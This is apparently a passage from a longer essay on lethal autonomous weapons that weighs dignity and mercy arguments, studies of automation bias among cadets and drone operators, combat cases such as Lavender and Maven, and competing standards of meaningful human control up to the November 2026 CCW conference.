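For Heyns, dignity means others must take each person seriously as separate and irreplaceable. An autonomous weapon responds to its surroundings generically, so each death is indistinguishable from many others. He compares this to mandatory death sentences, which tribunals have condemned for the same reason.

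But soldiers who fire artillery or drop bombs do not consider each person they may kill either. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places AI in a line of developments, including long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons fired from a distance, that each moved those who use force further from those who suffer it. On this account, AI speeds up the trend but does not fundamentally change the moral structure that governs war. If it is acceptable to shell a trench without knowing who is in it, the lack of individual consideration cannot be what makes autonomous weapons wrong.

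Heller points out that humanitarian law mostly sorts people by what an attacker can see. A uniformed soldier is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks it helps soldiers comply, because people are very bad at reading each other's minds.

Moyes answers that an artillery officer has at least judged that there is a target at a particular place and time. This distinguishes shells from sensor weapons, but it does not show that the officer has considered anyone as an individual. Opponents of autonomous weapons could say that shelling unseen people is also an affront to dignity, and that everyone has got used to it. That position is consistent, but it extends their objection to most of modern warfare.

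A better approach is to ask what the autonomous weapon replaces. If the drone replaces a barrage on a column of tanks, the crews lose no human attention, because no gunner would have been looking at them. The sentry gun replaces a guard who would have seen the man, heard him shout and perhaps noticed the child on his back. Even if the improved gun reacts correctly to all of these, the man has lost another person's attention. How much that attention is worth is a moral question, but the history of artillery does not show that it is worthless.

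### Bearing the decision

In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, which called for national moratoria on autonomous weapons, Heyns argued that a human being must decide to use lethal force and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. Human Rights Watch refers to the psychological burden that people carry after killing. Feeling this burden is different from being legally responsible, since a court can convict someone who doesn't feel it, and people can feel it after a lawful killing.

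This claim is the easiest to satisfy without anyone deliberating before each shot. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can use autonomous systems to extend their own will while keeping both control and responsibility. This describes the drone's commander fairly well. He chose the area and the half-hour, he expects tank crews to die, and he can regard their deaths as his doing although he never saw them. It fits the sentry gun badly, because the soldiers who switched it on months earlier may have gone home by the time it kills someone, and may never hear about it.

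Having a person approve every strike does not guarantee much either. Schwarz and Renic describe AI targeting systems, such as the American Project Maven, that suggest targets for a human to authorise. They quote an account of people approving as many as 80 targets in an hour, an average of 45 seconds each, in a rapid rhythm of "Accept, Accept, Accept". A human made every decision, but it is doubtful that anyone assumed responsibility for each life lost in the way Heyns wanted.

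Shany and Shereshevsky would find this arrangement less troubling. They think a formal power to refuse is enough, even if the operator nearly always defers to the machine, because soldiers under heavy pressure still have enough agency for courts to hold them responsible. Armies could easily meet this standard, but it would leave the person targeted with very little of the hope that Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve.

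### What existing law supports

A chance of mercy is not a legal right, and the complaint in *Ceballos* that trap guns are "without mercy" did not make it one. If Orwell had fired and hit the man, no rule of war would have been broken, and the man's family could not have complained that Orwell had failed to notice his trousers. The claims differ a good deal in their legal standing, which also depends on whether the killing happens in combat:

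| Claim | Policing | Combat |
|---|---|---|
| People must refuse manifestly unlawful orders | Existing law | Existing law |
| A human must be free to spare a lawful target | Seldom matters, because the law permits killing only as a last resort | The law allows mercy, but no settled rule requires anyone to preserve the opportunity for it |
| The killer must grasp what a life is worth | Moral proposal with some support in human rights law | Moral proposal with weaker support |
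| Somebody must consider the victim as an individual | The law requires an individual assessment, but whether a human must make it is disputed | Required for exceptions such as surrender, otherwise a moral proposal |
| Somebody must bear the decision | Partly reflected in duties to investigate killings | Partly reflected in commanders' duties |

The duty to refuse criminal orders is the firmest of these, but it binds only the people present and does not oblige an army to keep anyone in a position to refuse. The same gap weakens the argument from permission. Nobody disputes Shany and Shereshevsky's point that the law of war permits killing without requiring it, but this does not mean that a human must decide each time whether to kill.

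Shany and Shereshevsky try to close the gap with the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" where treaties are silent. Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. Shany and Shereshevsky also see a danger in relying on it, because if humanitarian lawyers derive new duties from the principle of humanity, military lawyers may derive new permissions from military necessity. They would prefer states to agree on a specific rule.

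Human rights law offers more support for the argument from dignity. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mentions dignity mainly as the source of other rights, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects it directly. In war, humanitarian law normally takes priority because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law should take priority on this question. They reason that humanitarian law does not address human control, just as it has few rules on privacy and data protection, so human rights law can fill the gap. The argument is ingenious, but humanitarian law does address whom an army may kill, and a state could reply that the absence of a rule on human control means that human control is not required. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that states may not accept their view.

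Paragraph 65 of General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 interpretation of the right to life, comes closest to an official statement. The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It concluded that states should not develop and use them, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

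This puts the burden of proof on states that want the weapons, and its mention of compassion brings the argument from mercy into a legal document. But the Committee did not say that a machine without compassion always violates the right to life, and its general comments are authoritative interpretations, not treaties. Heyns and Shany were both members when the Committee adopted this comment, so the paragraph is not entirely independent support for their arguments.

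The Committee went further in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly. According to Human Rights Watch, the Committee declared that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly if the weapons can use lethal force without meaningful human intervention. The prohibition has no exception for a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the police. It covers demonstrations, where the law already requires officers to judge people individually, and the Committee has written nothing as absolute about the battlefield.

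## How well human judgement works as a safeguard

Many arguments for human involvement assume that people would catch a weapon's mistakes. If the drone has to send each target to an operator for approval, the operator protects the farmer only by recognising the tractor and refusing approval. The operator can also make the opposite mistake by blocking a strike on a real tank, which may then shell a town.

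Psychologists call over-reliance on a machine *automation bias*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can weaken a person's ability to control an AI system. An operator who approves a strike on the tractor because the drone labelled it a tank makes an error of commission. An operator who overlooks a surrender because the drone raised no alarm makes an error of omission. The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine is more reliable.

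### Experiments with military cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which tested 236 cadets who will soon be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds, to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

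The comparison group was 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university, drawn from a 2022 run of the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Among all 9,000, over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident, rather than falling steadily as knowledge rose.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. The description had little effect on how often the public changed their answers.

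This is fairly good news for human review, but it doesn't mean that cadets would catch 92 per cent of a machine's mistakes. The percentages appear to include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake unaided, so bad advice probably overturned a larger share of correct first answers. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, about what guessing would achieve, against 77 per cent for the cadets. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have some reason to listen to an adviser, so part of the gap may reflect skill at the task.

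Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the cadets and the public took part three years apart and the cadets knew more about AI. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials and the public in 45 per cent, but these figures seem to include people who already agreed with the advice and so had nothing to change. The figures are therefore a poor measure of how often people wrongly overrule a machine.

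Weighing civilian lives against soldiers' lives often has no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an assistant in simulated command exercises. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. At the end, each cadet chose on a five-point scale how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant then recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which was to sacrifice all the civilians and save all the soldiers.

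Thirty cadets changed their answers, in almost the same proportion whether the robot (49 per cent) or the person (48 per cent) advised them. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed their answers again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering the question. The result still casts some doubt on Saxon's view that humans should decide when military necessity conflicts with humanity, because an adviser, human or machine, may sway them most easily on those decisions.

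### When the advice is worthless

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found that people deferred far more. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes and left the decision to them. They did not know that its opinions were random.

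The first experiment had 135 participants and the second, which ran online, had 423:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. It made little difference whether the robot looked human or was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

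These findings are easy to exaggerate. The reversal rates cover every disagreement, including those in which the participant's first answer was wrong, so they do not mean that people abandoned two-thirds of their *correct* decisions. Participants were less likely to change an answer that was correct, or one that identified civilians. Holbrook and colleagues also designed the task to create uncertainty. Participants' average confidence was only about 55 out of 100, and those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. The researchers stress that the task did not model real military target identification, and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

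None of these laboratory tasks involved real danger, and a cadet has much less training than an experienced targeting officer. These differences could bias the results either way, because training might make reviewers more sceptical, while fear and pressure from superiors might make them more compliant.

In the West Point and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but someone who reviews a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation might reduce overtrust. If so, routine target review could produce more deference than the experiments did, because the experiments already included some of that deliberation.

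### What happened in combat

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* links these incidents to automation bias. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

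People have also made fatal mistakes by disregarding a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system showed that the plane was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of algorithm aversion. Another explanation is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The two explanations are compatible, since a captain convinced that an attack was coming would also distrust contrary readings from an instrument.

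People have also made deadly errors without a machine's recommendation. In August 2021 American forces in Kabul expected a suicide attack from a particular make and model of car. They watched a car that matched, overlooked signs that it was the wrong one, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In the Kunduz hospital attack, the attackers took the building's arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. An operator who approved the drone's targets could misread evidence in the same way.

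The most disputed case is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked suspected militants in Gaza as targets. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes a source who told +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its databases were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

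Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that reviews took only seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting, they attribute the problem to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, slower review might not have helped much, because a reviewer can spend an hour on a file and still approve it if the rules treat weak evidence as sufficient. But if the source's account is accurate, even the quick check had some value, since it could stop a strike when the machine had marked a woman by mistake. Neither the anonymous account nor the official denial gives the share of wrong targets that reviewers rejected, which is the figure most needed here.

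Similarly, the record from 2026 shows that a few people can now process many more targets, but not how many mistakes they find. In its war against Iran, the United States reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues consider such software an important reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. They also report that twenty people in an American corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff.

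The best-known example of a person stopping a mistaken attack comes from nuclear defence. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Petrov could not order a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have noticed the mistake without him, but he used information that the satellite system lacked. The Israeli officers who disobeyed or altered Major Melinki's curfew order are another example, although they were correcting a commander rather than a machine.

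A strike that somebody stops kills nobody and often leads to no public inquiry, so the shortage of famous examples is poor evidence of how often it happens. The disasters also lack a comparison group, because nobody can rerun the Iraq war with fully automatic Patriots, or with none, and count the aircraft shot down.

### Are soldiers a fair benchmark?

Heller, who doubts that compassion makes human soldiers more humane than machines, also doubts their judgement. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions. The article collects experiments that suggest real people fall well short of this:

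| Influence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Bias | American cadets more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress |
| Fatigue | 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants |
| Fear | Anxious police officers made the wrong decision about whether to shoot almost 20% of the time, nearly twice as often as calmer ones |
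| Anger | Angry American soldiers were more likely to kick and hit non-combatants |

Experience often doesn't prevent biased judgement. In one simulation, naval officers assessed the threat from approaching aircraft using radar signals, flight schedules and radio messages, and the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees. In another, Patriot operators reached different conclusions from the same information depending on the order it arrived in, because early clues had too much influence.

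Heller adds that a human supervisor does not solve the problem. According to research the article cites, automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and warning people that the machine may be wrong does not prevent the bias. Reminding them of the machine's mistakes may instead make them distrust it when it is right. Heller would therefore rather have people certify a weapon before use than control it during combat.

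The evidence on fear and exhaustion applies better to a guard at the line than to an operator in a distant control room, who may have slept well and is in no danger. Both are prone to confirmation bias and to giving early clues too much weight. The West Point results suggest that Heller is too pessimistic about automation bias, since most cadets resisted wrong advice when they could check it.

Bo objects that nobody has good statistics on how often humans select the wrong target in war, so there is no human error rate to compare a machine's with. A machine's test results also may not carry over to a new battlefield. Bo also thinks comparing humans with machines is misleading because the two work together. People label the data a targeting system learns from and decide, for example, that frequently changing phone numbers is a sign of being a fighter. The system's suggestions then influence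 the people who choose targets. If an innocent man dies because he changed his phone number, the people and the system both contributed to the error.

Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of portraying human soldiers as irredeemably flawed while comparing them with an imaginary, perfectly rational machine. Heller replies that a weapon need only comply with humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers would in the same situation, and that the state must show that it does. Weapons might meet this standard soon at sea or in the air, but take decades to meet it in a crowded city. Statistics are missing, but Heller says that experiments at least indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes.

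The replies succeed against anyone who refuses to compare humans and machines at all. But the experiments in the table do not show how a machine would have done on the same tasks, so an error rate of almost 20 per cent among frightened police officers is not evidence that a robot would do better. Comparing a machine alone to a machine with a human reviewer is often more useful.

Heller observes that automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and concludes that humans should be in the loop if we cannot trust the weapon and out of it if we can. This is too simple, because a reviewer's value also depends on which mistakes the reviewer catches. Someone who makes different mistakes from an accurate machine may still catch some of its errors, while someone who believes everything a bad machine reports will catch none.

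### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose a machine proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are lawful and 100 are mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on testing people who work with AI, points out that one has to measure both how often they catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. The table therefore assumes both rates for each reviewer, using percentages invented for illustration.

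| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Lawful targets blocked | Wrong strikes | Lawful strikes | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Hurried | 40% | 5% | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Approves almost everything | 5% | 1% | 95 | 891 | 9.6% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The careful reviewer prevents 80 wrong strikes but also blocks 90 lawful ones. The reviewer who approves almost everything prevents only five wrong strikes, even though a human approved every strike that went ahead. The coin-tosser prevents 50, more than the hurried reviewer's 40, but only by blocking half of all strikes, which an army could also achieve by attacking half as often.

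Review tends to become routine when the machine is usually right. A reviewer who has approved fifty good targets in a row will probably look less closely at the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

A better machine also means that careful review blocks more lawful targets for each mistake it catches. If only 10 of the 1,000 targets are mistakes, the same careful reviewer catches eight of them and blocks 99 lawful targets, or about twelve for each mistake caught, compared with about one before. Commanders might then press reviewers to approve faster. But careful review could still be worthwhile if each mistake would kill a family and each blocked strike only meant looking again an hour later.

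So far the reviewer has had a fair chance of noticing any mistake. Now suppose that 60 of the original 100 mistakes come from misleading data that the reviewer also sees. For example, a fighter has given his phone to his brother, but both the machine and the reviewer's file still list it as the fighter's. The careful reviewer catches none of these 60 mistakes, but still catches 32 of the other 40 (80 per cent). Wrong strikes rise from 20 to 68, although the reviewer is just as careful.

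A second reviewer does not help much. If both reviewers read the same phone record, and either can block a strike, they still miss all 60 of the shared errors and one or two of the others. They would miss only 4 of the 100 errors if they made their mistakes independently. Two reviewers would also block 171 lawful targets instead of 90. The army would gain more by sending someone to find out who has the phone.

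Reviewers can even pick up a machine's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after its advice stopped, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. The tasks were not military, but the result suggests that a person who works with a targeting system for months may not remain an independent check on it.

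### Time, information and authority

A reviewer needs time to examine a target, information that could reveal a mistake, and authority to refuse. The cases differ in which of these people had:

| Case | Time | Information | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random robot advice | No limit on studying the final image | The symbol had disappeared | Full |
| West Point, easier rounds | Seconds for the first answer | Enough to check the advice | Full |
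| Patriot and the Tornado | About a minute | The system reported an enemy missile | Crew could hold fire |
| Lavender, by the disputed account | About 20 seconds | Mainly whether the target was a man | Formal approval required |
| Petrov | Minutes | No confirmation from ground radar | Could report a false alarm |

The first two rows suggest that information often matters more than time. Holbrook and colleagues let people study the final image for as long as they liked, but it no longer showed the symbol they needed to remember, and they usually deferred to the robot. The cadets had only seconds, but they could see the wings and tail, and they usually rejected wrong advice. The participants and tasks differed too much for this comparison to be a proper test. It is consistent with the arithmetic, though, where more time would not help the reviewer find an error that only an accurate phone record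 could reveal.

A machine's explanation may not help an operator judge whether its recommendation is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate than when they saw only its answer and its confidence. An operator who reads that the drone found "a turret and tracks" learns why the software classified the object as a tank. A separate camera angle or a call to a scout in the valley would be a better way to check whether it is one.

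Once reviewers have something to check, the time they spend on each target matters. At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 targets in less than six hours. At ten minutes each, the same list takes about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. An army must either staff those shifts or accept fewer strikes. If it bought the targeting system for its speed, it will be tempted to do neither, and reviewers will then have to check each target less carefully.

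A reviewer's authority matters only after they notice a mistake. Suppose the careful reviewer must refer every objection to a superior, who overrules half of them regardless of merit. Of the 80 mistaken strikes the reviewer detects, 40 go ahead anyway, so the total number of wrong strikes rises from 20 to 60. More time and better data would not prevent those 40. People may also fail to use the authority they have, as in the Norwegian study, where the cadets could have refused the order to shoot.

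Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who follows such a procedure may not have automation bias, and training him to be more sceptical would do little unless the procedure also changed.

Moving a guard from the line to a control room also changes what information he can get. He can ask a colleague for a second opinion, but he may see only the sentry gun's camera feed, the same feed that led to the gun's error.

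## What meaningful human control requires

In 2013 the advocacy group Article 36 began calling for *meaningful human control* over individual attacks. It wanted whoever starts an attack to have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, to act deliberately, and to be accountable for the outcome. Several rival standards proposed since then differ mainly over which of the three moments of decision needs a person and how much that person must know.

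### Control over each attack

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes worked out the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They began with two situations that they expected almost everyone to reject. In one, a machine applies force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer gives a signal, without understanding what is going on. To exclude both, Roff and Moyes proposed four elements:

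- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the place where it will operate.
- A person judges and acts in good time, and someone can still intervene.
- Somebody is accountable for what happens.

The commander of the tank-hunting drone could satisfy most of this list. The third element is difficult because nobody can intervene in the 22nd minute.

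The strictness of the standard also depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole thirty-minute patrol is one attack, the commander controls it by choosing the area and the time. If the drone strikes ten tanks and each strike is a separate attack, the commander has started ten attacks with one decision. Moyes has warned that armies could stretch the word "attack" until a single decision covers a long series of strikes. The ICRC's reading, under which each strike is an attack that begins at activation, does not remove this danger, because the commander must judge all ten strikes in advance but need not look at any of the tanks.

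### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), an Italian lawyer and an Italian philosopher, think no single degree of control suits every weapon. They distinguish five levels:

| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | A gunner who aims at a tank |
| L2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | An analyst who picks from a computer's suggestions |
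| L3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | The drone with an operator in the loop |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, but a supervisor can stop it | A ship's gun against missiles |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks within goals set beforehand | The drone or the sentry gun with no supervisor |

By default, people should exercise control at L1 or L2. Less control is acceptable only under a specific rule that states the conditions for an exception and the level of control that then applies. The main advantage of this approach over a flexible standard is that anyone who wants less control must justify the exception. The default excludes L3 because approving a single proposal is easy to do without thinking, whereas choosing between several targets makes a person compare them.

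The levels describe who takes each step but not how well they do it. A commander with good scouting reports who sends a drone into an empty desert at L5 may understand the likely results better than an analyst at L2 who has twenty seconds per target.

### The American standard

The main requirement of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the word "control". In a 2018 paper to the UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. It also argued that judgement matters more than manual control. For example, a pilot who fires a homing missile at a ship has judged that the ship should be hit, even though he cannot steer the missile afterwards.

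Under the directive, a weapon must finish its attacks within the period and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions. Developers must test it realistically. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects are exempt. These rules do not require a person to approve each target.

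These rules may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency Xinhua relaying *Washington Post* reporting, says that President Trump's deadline for updating the directive passed in early September 2026 and that no new version had appeared by late that month.

### The Red Cross limits

The ICRC wants states to prohibit some weapons outright instead of relying on a general standard. Its latest proposals are in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has hosted the UN talks. The ICRC proposes three limits:

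- No use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires.
- No autonomous weapons that are triggered by people, or whose target profile represents people.
- No use against objects other than military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships.

The ICRC defends the second limit partly because, once an army buys such weapons, police forces, border guards, armed groups and criminals might acquire them too. It also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which the weapons would not put civilians and surrendering soldiers at serious risk. The third limit is meant to exclude objects whose status can change during a mission, such as a bus that carries troops only in the morning.

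A soldier can check whether a weapon's target profile represents people much more easily than whether human control was "meaningful". But the rule is blunt. It would forbid a drone that recognises the face of one enemy commander whom officers have already identified and judged a lawful target, although Heyns would permit something similar against a hostage-taker. It would still allow the drone to kill tank crews, although the ICRC can answer that the distinction is about the risk of error, not whether people die.

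### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Heller would have people certify that a weapon performs well enough before an army uses it, and not intervene during combat. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, made a similar proposal in 2019, called "meaningful human certification". Certification places the important human judgement well before launch, mostly when people write and test the target profile.

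Certification lets evaluators measure performance, but it requires many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank less than once in 100 encounters, they need 299 independent trials without a mistake, because a drone with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass that many about 5 per cent of the time. To establish a rate below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. An update to the recognition software could force them to start again.

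The trials must also resemble the battlefield, where an enemy who learns how the drone recognises tanks may disguise them or put decoys next to a school. Certification can replace approval of each target, but a commander must still decide at launch whether the place and conditions match those in the certificate.

### The UN draft

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its chair asked delegations in 2025 whether control could come "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December that year, leaned towards yes. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should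 achieve this through measures such as the following:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command and with due regard for ethics.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.
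- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself.
- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A commander could satisfy all these measures before launch. Even the fourth does not require a supervisor if the drone disables itself after thirty minutes. The measures are also worded as things states "should" do, which is weaker than "must".

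The draft changed considerably before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The July version had already dropped the limit on targets, according to the ICRC, which wanted it restored. That version still separately required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. 谭, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards removed on the last day, including the requirement of "predictable" and "reliable" operation, the reference to ethics, and a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The two delegations reportedly brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

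The order of the words was also in dispute. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In Türkiye's statement on the final afternoon, the phrase had become "control and human judgment", according to a United Nations machine transcript. Read literally, this wording does not specify who or what exercises control. Türkiye added that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct human control throughout a weapon's use.

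The final report describes autonomous weapons more broadly than some states wanted. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an article by the lawyer Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. The chair explained that the description depends on a weapon's capability, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also drew nearly the same distinction as the Pentagon. A formation that officers have picked out is a "specific group of targets", but a class of objects from which the weapon chooses is not. The drone that searches for any enemy tank therefore falls within the description.

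### The November 2026 conference

On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members ended a review conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST, a legal news service, reports that they instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty that most members want.

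The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It relied on a paper it submitted in 2024, in which it asked the group to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 paper to the group, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, they carry out the whole task without human intervention, nobody can shut them down, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently needs all five to qualify. An off switch would exempt even the sentry gun, so China can support a ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to want.

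Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the draft. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Their joint paper, CCW (2025), praised the draft's "two-tier" approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts others. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, although JURIST says that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

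The UN Secretary-General has also called for a prohibition, but a narrower one than campaigners usually want. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the ban would cover weapons that both function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law. Weapons that function without human control or oversight but can comply would only be regulated.

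### What each argument needs

The arguments for human judgement do not all support the same standard, because they need a person at different moments and for different tasks.

| Argument | When it needs a human | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Trap-gun rule | Profile written, weapon launched | Predict what will set the weapon off, and leave it off if unsure |
| Reasonable commander | Weapon launched | Find out what is in the area, limit place and time, and cancel the launch |
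| Duty of discretion | Force released | Learn new facts about this target and change the decision |
| Freedom to refrain | Force released | Decline a lawful shot for any reason |
| Dignity: grasping what a life is worth | Launch or release, depending on the author | Understand that people will die |
| Dignity: considering the victim | Force released, or launch if the target is a known person | Consider facts about this individual |
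| Dignity: bearing the decision | Weapon launched | Expect the deaths, learn of them and accept them as his own doing |

The trap-gun rule requires the least human judgement. Under the Restatement's compensation rule, human judgement beforehand is prudent but not strictly required, though the criminal rule in *Ceballos* treats the owner much more strictly.

Discretion and the freedom to refrain both require a human operator at the moment of release. Discretion also requires fresh information, such as a video feed that shows the crew climbing out with their hands up. Refraining requires only a veto, but if the veto exists because the operator might feel pity, he must also be able to see that a person is there.

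A supervisor at L4 could provide both, if he has few enough strikes to watch. Suppose one person supervises twenty drones and each finds ten targets in thirty minutes. That is 200 strikes in 1,800 seconds, or nine seconds for each, assuming no two happen at once. At that pace the supervisor still formally has a veto but can hardly use it.

The American directive, the December draft, certification and the ICRC's three limits all allow the last human decision to come at launch or earlier, so they can satisfy the reasonable-commander test but not the duty of discretion or the freedom to refrain. Article 36's standard could satisfy all the arguments if each strike counts as a separate attack and the person who approves it really considers the target.

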